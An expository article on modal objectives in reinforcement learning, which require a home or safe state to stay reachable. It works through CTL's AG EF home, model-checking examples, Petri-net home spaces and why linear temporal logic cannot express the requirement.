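# Modal objectives in reinforcement learning: tasks that require a goal or safe state to stay reachable

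## Tasks about what happens and tasks about what stays possible

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (usually a computer program) learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Most of the tasks it is given concern what it does or causes, such as winning a game, leaving a maze or picking up a can. A modal objective judges the agent by what remains possible from the states it visits, and not only by what happens. The standard example is the instruction "you should always be able to return to the start state", which Skalse and Abate (2024) use to introduce the idea in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. In a version published under the same title in conference proceedings in 2023, they had already called modal problems a new class that nobody in the field had treated systematically.

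An agent can obey an instruction to keep its depot reachable without ever going back there. A delivery robot could leave the depot, drive to the far end of town and work there until it wears out. It would still have obeyed, provided that the route back was always open and its battery always held enough charge for the trip. Returning would have proved that the robot was able to return, but the fact that it never did isn't enough alone to show whether it could have.

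Requirements of this kind arise wherever a mistake can be irreversible. A mobile robot must always have enough charge to reach its charger. A program that changes files and settings on a computer must keep it possible to restore a known working configuration, even if no one ever does. A system that acts on people's behalf must always leave them able to stop it, even if they never want to.

### Categorical and modal facts

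Philosophers distinguish categorical facts, which concern only what is actually so, from modal facts, which concern what could, must or cannot be so. Skalse and Abate borrow the distinction and illustrate it with the Eiffel Tower. It is a categorical fact that the tower is brown, and a modal fact that it could have had another color. A modal claim can be stronger or weaker than the categorical claim it resembles. "Nothing can travel faster than light" is stronger than "nothing travels faster than light", which would be true even if faster travel were possible but never occurred. "The robot can return" is weaker than "the robot returns", since a robot that returns must be able to.

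A modal claim is hard to assess until one knows which kind of possibility it involves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) opens with ten sentences about what cannot be, including that nothing can outrun light, that you cannot leave the palace, and that you cannot castle in chess while your king is in check. The first is true because of a law of nature, the second because the door is locked, and the third because of the rules of the game. The same sentence can also be true in one sense and false in another. Caesar could have left the palace in the sense that the doors were unlocked, but not in the sense that matters for keeping his promise to meet Cleopatra there.

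For reinforcement learning, Skalse and Abate define possibility in terms of the transition function, which gives the probability of each next state after each action. A ban does not make a move impossible in this sense. A robot whose owner has told it to keep out of the elevator can still come down by elevator. Possibility in this sense also does not depend on what the agent believes. Someone who has not yet looked into a pit may say that there could be a ladder in it, but this "could" is about the speaker's evidence, a use that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes as epistemic. If the pit has no ladder and no other way up, the transition function gives the climb a probability of zero.

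Everyday talk about abilities also covers abilities that nobody is using. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a person who has the ability to raise her arm while she is not raising it, much as a glass is fragile before anyone breaks it. The entry also distinguishes general from specific abilities. A trained tennis player without a racquet or ball still has the general ability to serve, but she has the specific ability only when she is at the service line with everything she needs. Possibility under the transition function is closer to specific ability, because it depends on the agent's current state as well as on how well it was built or trained. For example, a robot with excellent climbing arms cannot get out if it is at the bottom of a sheer, smooth shaft.

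### Decision processes

Defining "possible" exactly requires a model of the environment, usually a Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's 2018 textbook on reinforcement learning, describes this model in full. At each discrete time step, the environment is in some state s, the agent picks an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′ with probability τ(s′ | s, a), where τ is the transition function. The Markov assumption is that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still affects the future. For example, if the bridge behind a robot has collapsed, the state has to include that fact.

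Sutton and Barto treat whatever an agent cannot change at will as part of its environment, which usually includes a robot's own motors and any person who might come to its aid. Where this line is drawn affects whether the agent is counted as able to return to an earlier state. In one of their examples, an office robot collects empty soda cans and can go back to its home base to recharge. If it keeps searching while its charge is low, the battery may run out, and then someone has to rescue and recharge the robot, which receives a reward of −3. Because the rescue is part of the transition function, the robot can always get back to a full charge. Without a rescuer, an empty battery would be a state with no exit. Training in episodes can hide the same danger, because the environment returns to a start state after each episode and no mistake lasts beyond the episode in which the agent made it.

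A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The policy and the transition function together produce a trajectory, which is one infinite sequence of states and actions that the agent goes through. Skalse and Abate count any infinite sequence of states and actions as a trajectory, even one that is impossible in the given environment, while *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) counts only those in which every transition has a probability above zero. The narrower definition is more convenient for asking what an agent can do in a particular environment.

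Whether home is reachable depends only on which transition probabilities are zero. The graph of possible moves has a circle for each state, and an arrow from one state to another wherever some action has a chance of leading there. Home is reachable from a state if a chain of arrows leads from that state to home. The graph includes arrows for moves that the agent never makes under its policy.

Rewards enter separately. A Markov reward is a number for each step that depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. The agent tries to maximize the expected value of the discounted return

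G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on, and where the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less the later it comes. An agent that receives 1 at every step forever has a return of 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9. The value function V^π(s) gives the expected return of an agent that starts in state s and follows the policy π from there on.

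Ordinary rewards account for some possibilities, because an expected return averages over the trajectories that chance may produce while the agent follows its policy. But an action that the policy never picks has no weight in this average, even when the action is available. Skalse and Abate use this difference to distinguish modal tasks, in which the evaluation depends on both the distribution of trajectories that the agent generates and what the agent could have done along them.

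### Home, field and pit

An example with three states, home, field and pit, is enough to show the difference. The agent starts at home, and every action is deterministic. From home the agent can stay or walk to the field. From the field it can stay, go back or jump into the pit. In the pit it can stay or try to climb out. In world 1 the pit has no ladder, so climbing leaves the agent in the pit. World 2 adds a ladder, which lets the agent climb out and return home. The task gives a reward of +1 for each step that starts in the pit, and the discount factor is 0.9.

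| State | Action | Next state in world 1 | Next state in world 2 | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | stay | home | home | 0 |
| home | walk | field | field | 0 |
| field | stay | field | field | 0 |
| field | go back | home | home | 0 |
| field | jump | pit | pit | 0 |
| pit | stay | pit | pit | 1 |
| pit | climb | pit | home | 1 |

The two worlds have the same states, actions and rewards, and their graphs differ by a single arrow. In world 1, the only arrow out of the pit leads back into it. In world 2, an arrow runs from the pit to home, so home is reachable from every state.

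An agent that walks to the field and stays there earns no reward and never returns home. It still obeys the instruction in both worlds, because at any moment it could get home in one step.

In both worlds, the optimal policy is to walk to the field, jump into the pit and stay there, because the agent cannot reach the pit any sooner and no step gives a reward above 1. The policy's value is 10 in the pit, 0.9 × 10 = 9 in the field, where the first reward is one step away, and 0.81 × 10 = 8.1 at home. An agent that follows it from home visits the same states in both worlds (home, field, pit, pit and so on), takes the same actions and collects the same rewards. In world 1 it can no longer get home after its second move, while in world 2 it could climb out at any later step but never does. A supervisor with a complete log of the run could not tell whether the agent had broken the instruction without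 knowing whether the pit has a ladder.

She might try to get around this by requiring something that can be checked from a log, such as being home at every third step. In world 2 the best an agent can then do is repeat a cycle of walking, jumping and climbing. It collects 1 at every third step, for a return of 0.81/(1 − 0.729), or about 2.99, compared with 8.1 for staying in the pit. In world 1 the requirement keeps the agent out of the pit, so it earns nothing. The requirement does ensure that the agent can return home, since it has to keep doing so, but it also forces a lot of unnecessary climbing.

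The designer could instead change the reward. A large enough penalty for jumping keeps the agent out of the pit both in world 1, where the jump is a disaster, and in world 2, where it is harmless. Sutton and Barto's "reward hypothesis" is that goals and purposes in general can be thought of as the maximization of expected cumulative reward. Abel, Dabney, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found exceptions in tasks that no Markov reward can express. Skalse and Abate prove that, apart from degenerate cases, no single ordinary reward function expresses a modal task in every environment.

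Skalse and Abate give one reason to use a modal task even though only actual outcomes do harm. An agent can be told never to enter an unsafe state, or never to enter a state from which it could quickly enter an unsafe one. They argue that the second instruction is preferable if the agent trains in a simulator and is then deployed in the real world, because an imperfect simulator may understate the risk and the second instruction leaves some margin. They offer this as a consideration and did not test it experimentally. The argument is plausible when the simulator is wrong about how likely or how near a danger is, but it fails when the simulator includes an escape route that the real world lacks. Suppose the simulator is world 2, where the pit has a ladder, and the real pit is the one in world 1, which has none. An agent that learned in the simulator which states it can get home from will jump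 into the real pit, because jumping carried no penalty in the simulator, and it will be unable to get out.

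## The formula AG EF home

Whether an agent can still get home depends on the graph of possible moves, so an exact version of the instruction has to refer to that graph. Computation tree logic (CTL), which Allen Emerson and Edmund Clarke introduced in 1981, has formulas that are true or false at a state and can refer to all or some of the paths that start there. Tripakis (2019), in *Formal Specification*, uses AG EF init to require that a system can return to its initial state from any state it reaches. Replacing init with home gives AG EF home.

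A path is an infinite sequence of states in which each state has an arrow to the next. Two of the operators describe a single path. G ("always") means that something is true at every state on the path, and F ("eventually") means that it is true at one state or more, where the current state counts as part of the path. The other two operators fix which paths are meant: A stands for all paths from the current state and E for at least one. In CTL every G or F comes directly after an A or an E, which gives four combinations:

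- EF home: some path from here reaches home.
- AF home: every path from here reaches home sooner or later.
- EG home: some path from here stays in home forever.
- AG home: every path from here stays in home forever.

One formula can stand inside another. AG EF home is true at a state s if EF home is true at every state on every path from s, and the states on those paths are simply the states reachable from s. If s →* t means that a chain of zero or more arrows leads from s to t, then

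AG EF home is true at s if and only if, for every t with s →* t, there is a state h in home with t →* h.

The route home may differ for each reachable state t and may have any length. The agent must still be able to return after it has reached home once, because the states reachable from home are also among the t's. The formula is equivalent to "not EF (not EF home)", which means that the agent cannot reach a state from which it cannot get home.

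### Searching backward from home

In lecture slides from Cambridge, Gordon gives a simple procedure for finding the states where a formula like EF home is true. It starts by marking the home states. Each round then marks every state that has an arrow to a marked state, and the procedure stops when a round adds nothing new. After n rounds, the marked states are those from which home is at most n moves away. On a finite graph the procedure must stop, since each round before the last adds at least one state.

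| Round | Marked in world 1 (no ladder) | Marked in world 2 (ladder) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | home | home |
| 1 | home, field | home, field, pit |
| 2 | home, field | home, field, pit |

The search marks the field in round 1 because the agent can go back home from it. In world 2 it marks the pit in the same round, because climbing the ladder leads straight home. In world 1 the pit leads only to itself, so the search ends without marking it. The returnable region is the set of states from which the agent can still reach home, which is {home, field} in world 1 and all three states in world 2. A state belongs to this region if at least one chain of arrows leads from it to home.

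A second backward search gives AG EF home. It starts from the states that the first search left unmarked and finds every state that can reach them. In world 1 it starts from the pit, adds the field because of the jump, and then adds home because of the walk to the field, so AG EF home is false at all three states. In world 2 the first search marked every state, so AG EF home is true everywhere.

The formula is false at home in world 1 because A covers every path in the graph, including those through a jump. The result is about world 1 with all its moves, so it doesn't show that an agent that only walks between home and the field does anything wrong. To judge that agent, one can check EF home at each state the agent visits, and it is true at all of them.

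The search also ignores how likely an arrow is and who has to bring the move about. Gordon works through a circuit whose state consists of three bits, for a request, a memory bit and an acknowledgment. He looks for the states that can lead to 111, where all three are on. Round 1 adds 101 and 110, round 2 adds 100, and round 3 adds the remaining four, so 111 is always reachable. From 000, however, the circuit gets there only if the request bit is on for three steps in a row, and the request comes from outside the circuit. (Finding a region in which an agent can remain despite chance takes a different computation.)

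### Formulas that are easy to confuse with it

Several other conditions resemble AG EF home, but a few small graphs are enough to tell them apart. Each row of the table gives the results at the start state.

| Graph | EF home | AG EF home | AG AF home | The agent can undo every reachable move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World 1, starting at home | true | false | false | no |
| World 2, starting at home | true | true | false | yes |
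| Shuttle: home → field, field → home; start at home | true | true | true | yes |
| Launch: slipway → harbor, harbor → harbor; start at the slipway, home is the harbor | true | true | true | no |
| Cut-off line: station A → station B, B → A; start at A, home is a depot with no track to it | false | false | false | yes |

EF home means only that home is reachable now. In world 1 it is true in the field, even though the agent's next move can make home permanently unreachable. EF home is also much easier to test. The newsletter Computer Things notes that a tool that can only check "always" statements is enough, because one can ask it to prove that the system never reaches a given state, and a counterexample is a route there. This method doesn't work for "always possible" statements such as AG EF home, because refuting them requires both a route to some state and a proof that no continuation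 from that state leads home.

AG AF home is true when return is unavoidable. In a two-state example from Tripakis, a fault takes a system out of its working state and a recovery brings it back. Recovery is always possible, but the system can also stay in the faulty state forever, so AG EF working is true and AG AF working is false. The same is true of home in World 2, where the agent can sit in the pit and never use the ladder. In the dining philosophers puzzle, two diners can keep eating in such a way that the neighbor between them starves. Memmi (2023), in *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets*, points out that it is still possible at any moment for any of them to eat.

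GF home, which contains no A or E, is a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL). LTL formulas are true or false of a single trajectory, and GF home is true of a trajectory that visits home infinitely often. It is true of all paths from a state exactly when AG AF home is true at that state. On a single trajectory, either GF home or AG EF home can hold without the other. An agent in world 1 that never leaves home satisfies GF home, but AG EF home is false there because the agent could walk off and jump. An agent in world 2 that stays in the pit violates GF home, but AG EF home is true at every state it passes through. In the same lecture, Tripakis states the theorem that no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF home.

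"The agent can undo every move" is ambiguous. If it means undoing each move in a single step, it is stricter than AG EF home requires. In world 2, for example, the agent can't get from the pit back to the field in one action, but it can climb out and then walk there. If the agent may take any number of steps to undo a move, the condition is much closer to AG EF home, and in one important case the two are equivalent.

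### When home is the start state

A graph is strongly connected if a path leads from each of its states to every other. Let home consist of the start state alone, and consider only the states reachable from it. Then three conditions are equivalent:

1. AG EF home is true at the start state.
2. The graph of reachable states is strongly connected.
3. For every arrow x → y between reachable states, some path leads from y back to x.

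Suppose condition 1 holds, and take any two reachable states x and y. The agent can get from x to the start state, and from there to y because y is reachable, which proves condition 2. Condition 3 follows because strong connection also guarantees a path from y to x.

Condition 3 implies condition 1. Any reachable state t has some route to it from the start state. The agent can undo the last move of that route by some path, then the move before it, and so on until it is back at the start, so home is reachable from t.

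Memmi proves that the first two conditions are equivalent and calls a system that meets them reversible, the usual term in the study of Petri nets. He adds that every reachable state in such a system is a home state, meaning that the system can always get back to it. So if an agent can always return to its starting point, it can also always get to any other state that was reachable from there. World 2 is reversible. In world 1, a single irreversible jump breaks all three conditions.

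The equivalence fails when home is somewhere other than the start. The ship cannot go back up the slipway after a launch, but it can always reach the harbor. The train on the cut-off line can undo all its moves but can never reach the depot. A ban on irreversible moves would therefore prevent the ship's launch unnecessarily, and it would not help the train reach the depot.

For an arbitrary home on a finite graph, AG EF home can be checked by dividing the reachable states into strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of states that can all reach one another. The formula is true at the start state exactly when every component with no arrow leading out contains a home state. If one of these components has no home state, an agent that enters it can never get home. If they all have one, the agent can always reach such a component and then follow a path inside it to a home state.

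In world 1, the pit is the only component with no way out, so AG EF pit is true there, and the pit is the only state that always remains reachable. The formula can be true of a trap as well as a refuge, so a designer who wants it to protect something has to choose a home worth returning to.

### Choosing the features of home

So far home has been a single state. This stops working once the state includes anything that never returns to an earlier value. Suppose the running example also has a clock that goes up by one with each action. The agent starts in the state (home, 0) and can never return to it after its first action, even if that action was to stay at home. Every other exact state also becomes unreachable once the clock passes its reading. So if home is one exact state, AG EF home is false everywhere, with or without a ladder.

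The remedy is to define home as a set of states that share chosen features and may differ in everything else. If home contains every state in which the agent's location is home, whatever the time, then AG EF home is again true everywhere in world 2 and false everywhere in world 1. Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, uses this kind of target. His example has two whole numbers, x and y, which both start at 0. Each step changes x by one or, if x is 0, changes y by one. The target is the set of states in which y is 17, whatever the value of x. The system can always reach it by first bringing x to 0 and then moving y to 17.

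A fuel gauge is harder to handle than a clock because fuel affects which moves are possible. The gauge has to be part of the state, or the graph would contain routes that an empty tank rules out. But if the vehicle can never refuel, no exact state with fuel in the tank is always reachable, since the vehicle could drive until the tank is empty. The designer can solve this by leaving fuel out of the definition of home, so that home means being at the depot with any amount of fuel. EF home is then true wherever the tank holds enough for the drive back. AG EF home is false if the vehicle could get stranded, and this time the result reflects a real danger.

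Which features to include in the definition of home depends partly on what matters. If home only means being at the depot, a wrecked robot that is towed back there counts as home. If the definition also specifies every scratch on the paint, a new scratch on the first day makes home unreachable. Memmi leaves this kind of choice to an "observer", such as a designer or a test engineer, who selects the level of information to take from a model.

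Adding a feature to home is also different from requiring that feature to stay reachable separately. Suppose a robot runs on a short track between a charger and a depot, and each trip uses a little charge. It can always get to a state with a full battery, and it can always get to the depot. But it never has a full battery at the depot, so the formula is false if home requires both. Memmi states the general fact that a system may always be able to return to each of two sets of states, but not always to their intersection. Alternatives also differ from separate requirements. If a robot must choose between two one-way bridges, each leading to a different depot, it can reach some depot from every state, but neither depot is reachable from every state.

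### Resets, deadlocks and Petri nets

Engineers use AG EF formulas mainly to check that a system cannot get irrecoverably stuck. Watt, in *Hoare Logic and Model Checking*, gives the example AG (EF Restart), which is true if the system can get to a restart from any state. Memmi observes that many systems begin in an idle state from which all their functions are available, so being able to return to it is important. Designers usually guarantee this with a reset that works in every state. Modelers tend to leave the reset out because it would add an arrow from every state in the graph. Leaving it out also makes the check more informative, because a model that includes the reset satisfies the formula however badly the rest of the design behaves.

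Chip designers met the same difficulty when looking for deadlocks, which are states or loops in which a circuit stops making progress. In *Easy deadlock verification and debug with advanced formal*, Arditi, Abikhattar and colleagues (2020) describe work by the chip designer Arm with a tool from the software company Mentor. The usual LTL check fails if the circuit has any run on which the awaited event never happens. They compare a circuit that could still reach the event to a koala that could leave its tree but doesn't, and one that can't reach it to a raccoon in a locked cage. The LTL check fails for both, while a CTL check fails only for the raccoon. Engineers who use the LTL check then have to add assumptions to rule out the harmless failures, for instance that every request eventually gets an answer, and a wrong assumption can hide a real bug.

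In *How to Use Formal Analysis to Prevent Deadlocks*, Ayari, Eslinger and Hupcey describe a circuit that can get stuck in one of its states. In that state, the circuit adds twice its input to a counter at each step, and it can leave only when the counter is 0. If the counter is odd on entry, adding even numbers keeps it odd, so it never reaches 0 and the circuit can never leave, whatever its inputs. Engineers do not have to write the CTL check themselves, because the tool derives it from the ordinary assertion.

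At Arm, Arditi and colleagues applied both checks to a large processor in development. In the unit that fetches instructions, deadlocks with a way out were frequent and harmless. A few had no way out, and some of these were design bugs that no other method had found. The proofs took a few minutes, and the CTL check added no overhead. The tool's maker and its customer wrote this account and gave no counts of bugs or false alarms, so it is better evidence that the distinction is useful than of how much it saves. When the tool finds a way out, it shows the event that opens it, and an engineer decides whether that event is acceptable. If the only way out is a warm reset or the detection of a fatal error, the team excludes it and runs the check again.

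Lamport is more skeptical about what such properties show. A user can always press the q key, so proving that a q might appear on the screen seems to add nothing worth knowing about the system. He considers possibility properties useful for checking the mathematical model, because a model that made it impossible to press the key would be wrong. This is convincing when the possibility depends on a user the designer does not control, but it fits the raccoon less well. If a correct model shows that a circuit can enter a state with no exit, the fault is in the circuit, not the model.

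The word "home" itself has a history in this field. A Petri net is a model of parallel processes in which places hold tokens, and transitions remove tokens from some places and add tokens to others. A state is the number of tokens in each place. Memmi dates the notion of a home space, a set of states that a net can always get to, to 1983. For a single state the usual term is home state, and a net can have one without being reversible, just as the ship has its harbor. Jančar and Leroux (2022), in *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity*, write the condition as

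Post\*(X) ⊆ Pre\*(H),

where Post\*(X) contains everything reachable from the starting states X, and Pre\*(H) everything that can reach H. This is AG EF home for sets of states, and the question whether a system is "always resettable" is their first example of it.

The number of tokens in a net may grow without limit, so the graph can be infinite and the backward search may never end. Jančar and Leroux prove that an algorithm can still always decide the question if X and H can be defined using only addition and comparison of whole numbers. An example of such a home is "at least two tokens in the first place, and as many in the second as in the third". The problem is Ackermann-complete, so in the worst case the time needed can outgrow any fixed tower of exponentials.

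## Why linear temporal logic cannot say it

It is a theorem that no LTL formula is equivalent to AG EF home, and the reason is how LTL formulas apply to whole systems. A system here is a graph of possible moves with a start state and labels for which basic facts, such as "the agent is at home", are true in each state. An LTL formula can use G, F, X ("at the next step") and U ("until"), but it has no equivalent of A or E. Under Gordon's definition, a system satisfies an LTL formula when the formula is true of every path from a start state. For example, a robot satisfies G(low battery ⇒ F charging) if, on every path it could take, charging eventually follows each moment of low battery.

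Under this definition, removing moves from a system can never make a true formula false, because the formula was already true of every path that remains. But it can falsify a statement about what is possible, such as "a safe state can be reached", because the removed move may have been the only way there.

### Removing the way home

Gordon uses this difference in a proof, which he credits to Huth and Ryan's textbook *Logic in Computer Science*. The proof uses two small graphs. The larger one has states s0 and s1, and a fact p is true only in s1. From s0 the system can stay or move to s1, and s1 leads only to itself. The smaller graph has only s0, which leads only to itself.

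1. AG EF p is true in the larger graph, because s0 can move to s1 and p is already true in s1.
2. The smaller graph has a single path, which stays in s0 forever. The larger graph has this path too.
3. Suppose some LTL formula φ were equivalent to AG EF p. Then φ would be true of every path in the larger graph, and so of the only path in the smaller one.
4. But AG EF p is false in the smaller graph, which has no state where p is true. So φ is not equivalent to it after all.

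The same proof applies to the example of the field and the pit. Removing the arrow from the pit to home turns the graph of world 2 into that of world 1. AG EF home is true in world 2 and false in world 1, but any LTL formula true in world 2 is also true in world 1.

LTL can't express the opposite of AG EF home either, though it can express the opposite of EF home, which is G(not home). Suppose an LTL formula ψ were true of all paths exactly when AG EF home is false. ψ would then be true of all paths in world 1, where the agent can get stuck. Removing the jump leaves the agent able only to go back and forth between home and the field, so AG EF home becomes true and ψ should fail on at least one path. But the remaining paths were all in world 1 already, so they still satisfy ψ.

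### Two worlds with the same traces

The proof by removing arrows compares systems whose paths differ, and it relies on the rule that a formula must be true of every path. It therefore does not rule out that a richer language for describing paths, or a different rule for applying it, would work. A second proof rules out both by using two systems with exactly the same traces (the sequences of labels along their paths).

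Worlds 1 and 2 have the same traces if the only label records whether the agent is at home or away. An agent in world 1 that avoids the pit can always be either at home or away at the next step, so the traces of world 1 include every sequence of "home" and "away" that begins with "home". World 2 allows these same moves from the same start, so its traces are the same. Yet AG EF home is false in world 1 and true in world 2.

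In world 1, an agent can produce the infinite trace "home, away, away, away, ..." in two ways. It can stay in the field forever, choosing at each step not to go home, or it can jump into the pit on its second move and have no choice but to stay away from then on. The jump is the fatal move, but it appears on the trace as just another "away".

The two worlds have the same set of such traces, so no requirement on the traces can separate the worlds, whether it must hold for all traces, most of them or only some. This applies to LTL and to stronger linear-time languages, such as automata that can check whether the agent is home at every second step. For LTL without the X operator, *Computation Tree Logic with Deadlock Detection* (2009) proves that two states satisfy the same formulas if and only if they have the same complete traces, apart from repetitions.

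### When the trace shows every state

If the labels identify each state, the worlds no longer have the same traces. Only in world 2 is there a trace that runs home, field, pit, home. A footnote in Tripakis's lecture *Temporal logic, CTL* (2019) points out that someone who had all the linear behaviors of a system could in principle reconstruct its branching behavior. The requirement then becomes:

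For every trace and every point on it, some trace agrees with it up to that point and reaches home at that point or later.

World 2 meets this condition, but world 1 fails it because no trace that begins home, field, pit returns home. The condition depends on full visibility, which ensures that two agents with the same trace so far are in the same state and have the same moves available. If traces recorded only "home" and "away", world 1 would pass, because the trace of an agent in the pit would match that of an agent still in the field, who can go home.

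Even with every state visible, the condition compares traces with one another, so it is not true or false of any single trace. For this reason, Lamport (2025) says in *A Science of Concurrent Programs* that a possibility is not a property of behaviors. A run in which a program sets x to 0 proves that the program can do so, but a run in which it doesn't does not show whether it can. The comparison must also cover every run the system could produce, so logs of its actual runs are not enough.

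Recording actions as well as states helps in the narrow case where climbing always has the same result. The formula G(climb ⇒ X home) is then true of every trajectory in world 2 and false of some in world 1, because one failed attempt shows that climbing can't work. But if the ladder in world 2 is slippery and each climb succeeds only half the time, an agent could fail at every attempt. This has probability zero, but it is still a path in the graph, so every trajectory of world 1 is also one of world 2, and the proof by removing arrows applies again.

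### Deleting the quantifiers

*Expressibility results for linear-time and branching-time logics* (Clarke and Draghicescu, 1989) gives a simple test for whether a CTL formula has an equivalent in LTL. If any LTL formula is equivalent to the CTL formula, then the one obtained by deleting every A and E from it must be equivalent too.

Deleting the quantifiers from AG EF p leaves GF p. In the larger of Gordon's graphs, the path that stays in s0 forever never reaches p, so the system does not satisfy GF p, although AG EF p is true there. The only candidate has failed, so AG EF p has no LTL equivalent. (On a finite graph where a fixed policy makes the choices, the two conditions do coincide with probability 1.)

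The only candidate for an LTL equivalent is the CTL formula with its path quantifiers removed. Any path can be treated as a complete system in which each state has exactly one successor. In such a system, "all paths" and "some path" mean the same thing, so the CTL formula is true of the system exactly when the formula without quantifiers is true of the path. An LTL equivalent would have to agree with the CTL formula on every such system, so it would be true of exactly the same paths as the formula without quantifiers.

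The test is more reliable than checking whether a formula contains an E, because a formula without one can still concern what is possible. Suppose a robot starts on a dock and may make one short trip, after which the dock locks it in for good. FG docked is true of every path, since the robot always ends up docked forever. AF AG docked means that on every path the robot reaches a point after which it cannot leave. This is false, because on the path where the robot never leaves, it could still leave at any time.

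Conversely, a formula with an E may have an LTL equivalent. *Deciding the Common Fragment of CTL with Past and LTL* (Benerecetti, Della Monica and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Mikołaj Bojańczyk that CTL needs E even for some requirements that LTL can express. It also reports that how to decide whether a given LTL formula has a CTL equivalent has been an open question for almost 40 years.

### Lamport on possibility

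Lamport had proved a version of the theorem in 1980, but he does not consider it a defect of linear-time logic. In a note on *Proving Possibility Properties*, he says that nobody wants possibility as a correctness requirement. In his view, it matters that a system never produces a wrong answer and that it eventually produces an answer, not that it might produce the right one.

Lamport suspects that requests for possibility are often badly worded requests for something else. For example, people may ask that a bank customer be able to withdraw money from an ATM. Lamport observes that he could withdraw money without even having an account if a meteorite of the right size hit the machine. People really want a guarantee that a customer who presses the right buttons must receive the money, and LTL can express that. The 2025 book adds that knowing something might happen is of almost no practical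 use without knowing how probable it is.

Lamport accepted checking possibility as a way to test models after he learned, to his surprise, that Bob Kurshan regularly used his own model checker (a program that tests whether a model of a system satisfies a formula) for this purpose. A model can pass its tests because it does nothing, since a program that never takes a step satisfies most requirements about what must not happen. So if a tool confirms that two processes never enter their critical sections at the same time, Lamport advises checking that a process can enter its critical section at all. He recommends this weak check, that a state can occur at least once, over the stronger "always possible" because it takes less effort, so people are more likely to do it.

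### Proving possibility without stating it

*Proving Possibility Properties* shows how to prove that a given system can always reach a state where P is true, even though no formula of linear-time logic has that meaning. Lamport works in the Temporal Logic of Actions (TLA), a linear-time logic in which a specification lists the possible start states, the steps the system may take, and fairness conditions, which exclude runs that put off certain steps forever. The proof has three parts, which world 2 can illustrate:

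1. Choose some of the allowed steps as a way of getting home. In world 2 these are climbing out of the pit, going back from the field, and staying at home.
2. Prove that a run which from some point on takes only these steps, and keeps taking them, visits home infinitely often. This is an ordinary linear-time statement.
3. Prove that the system can switch to these steps after any finite beginning of an allowed run.

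So at every point of every run, some continuation reaches home, whether or not the agent follows it. In world 1 the second part of the proof fails, as it should, because once a run has entered the pit, no continuation reaches home.

Lamport also proves that the method is complete. Whenever P is always possible, a suitable choice of steps exists, provided that one can prove the necessary facts about individual steps. His construction numbers each state by the fewest steps the system needs to reach P from there, then allows only steps that lower this number by one, until P is true. The number is the round in which the backward search from home would mark the state, so the allowed steps retrace that search in reverse.

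His book also gives a formula that refers to the program's own steps: from every reachable state, some sequence of allowed steps leads to a state where P is true. For a finite graph, the returnable region also makes it possible to express the property in LTL. Once the backward search has found this region, AG EF home amounts to the LTL requirement that the agent is always in it. In world 1 this requirement is G(not pit), and in world 2 it excludes nothing. A designer can therefore write an LTL formula for any one world whose graph she knows, including as an objective for a policy. But she has to write a new formula if the ladder breaks, whereas AG EF home stays the same.

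### Verifying a program and instructing an agent

In *Characterizing Kripke Structures in Temporal Logic*, Browne, Clarke and Grumberg call the choice between branching and linear time one of the most controversial issues in logics of programs. Lamport argued in 1980 that linear time was better for concurrent programs, partly because the branching-time logic he considered could not express fairness. In *Model-Checking*, Kfoury (2018) describes a similar trade-off between two standard logics, where LTL cannot express possibility and CTL cannot express fairness.

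Emerson and Halpern (1986), in *“Sometimes” and “Not Never” Revisited*, accept Lamport's theorem about possibility and strengthen it. Lamport's proof used systems in which the available moves could depend on how the system had reached its present state. Emerson and Halpern show that the theorem also holds when the moves depend only on the present state, as they do in a Markov decision process. But they reject his general conclusion because it rests on a comparison of two particular logics. They define a larger logic, CTL\*, in which A or E can precede any linear-time formula. CTL\* can express possibility, fairness, and combinations of the two, such as "some path on which every process keeps getting its turn leads home".

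*From Linear Time to Branching Time* (2005) notes that designers nevertheless often prefer linear time, and that the model checkers COSPAN and SPIN work with linear-time specifications.

Emerson and Halpern consider linear time generally adequate for verifying an existing program, because the typical question is whether something is true on all paths. They note that a complete specification of a program that makes its own choices may also have to require that alternative paths exist. Instructing an agent is closer to writing a specification, since the instructor has to state what she wants before there is a policy to verify. Skalse and Abate accordingly treat the ability to return as the task itself rather than as a check on a model.

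Lamport's treatment of the ATM suggests an alternative for agents. Suppose a robot has a recall button that its owner can press at any time, and we require G(pressed ⇒ F home). If this formula is true on every possible path, including those where the owner presses the button at the worst moment, the robot can always get home and will go home when asked. AG EF home guarantees only that it can get home, so Lamport's version is the better requirement for an owner with such a button. But it needs a robot that obeys the button, and in the field and the pit there is no button and the agent chooses every move. The formula must also be checked on all possible paths. If the owner checks only the runs the robot actually makes, a robot at the bottom of a pit with no ladder satisfies the formula as long as she doesn't press the button.

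## What "some path" means once a policy makes the choices

Before the agent has a policy, the graph of possible moves branches because the agent can choose among several actions and because chance can decide where an action leads. Once a policy fixes the actions, the graph branches only by chance, including any randomness in the policy itself. In the field and the pit nothing happens by chance, so an agent whose policy picks one action in every state has a single path ahead of it. "Some path leads home" then means only that the agent will be home at some point.

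"You should always be able to return home" can therefore mean two things for an agent that follows a policy π. Let the graph of π contain only the arrows that the agent may follow under π, and let the visited states be those it may enter by following them.

- The fixed-policy reading: from every visited state, some path in the graph of π leads home.
- The ability reading: from every visited state, some path in the full graph leads home, so the agent could get there by switching to another policy.

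Every arrow in the graph of π is also in the full graph, so a policy that passes under the fixed-policy reading also passes under the ability reading. The converse fails, as the running example shows.

| Policy, starting at home | World | Fixed-policy reading | Ability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the field and stay there | 1 or 2 | fails | passes |
| Shuttle between home and field | 1 or 2 | passes | passes |
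| Walk, jump and stay in the pit | 2 (ladder) | fails | passes |
| Walk, jump and stay in the pit | 1 (no ladder) | fails | fails |

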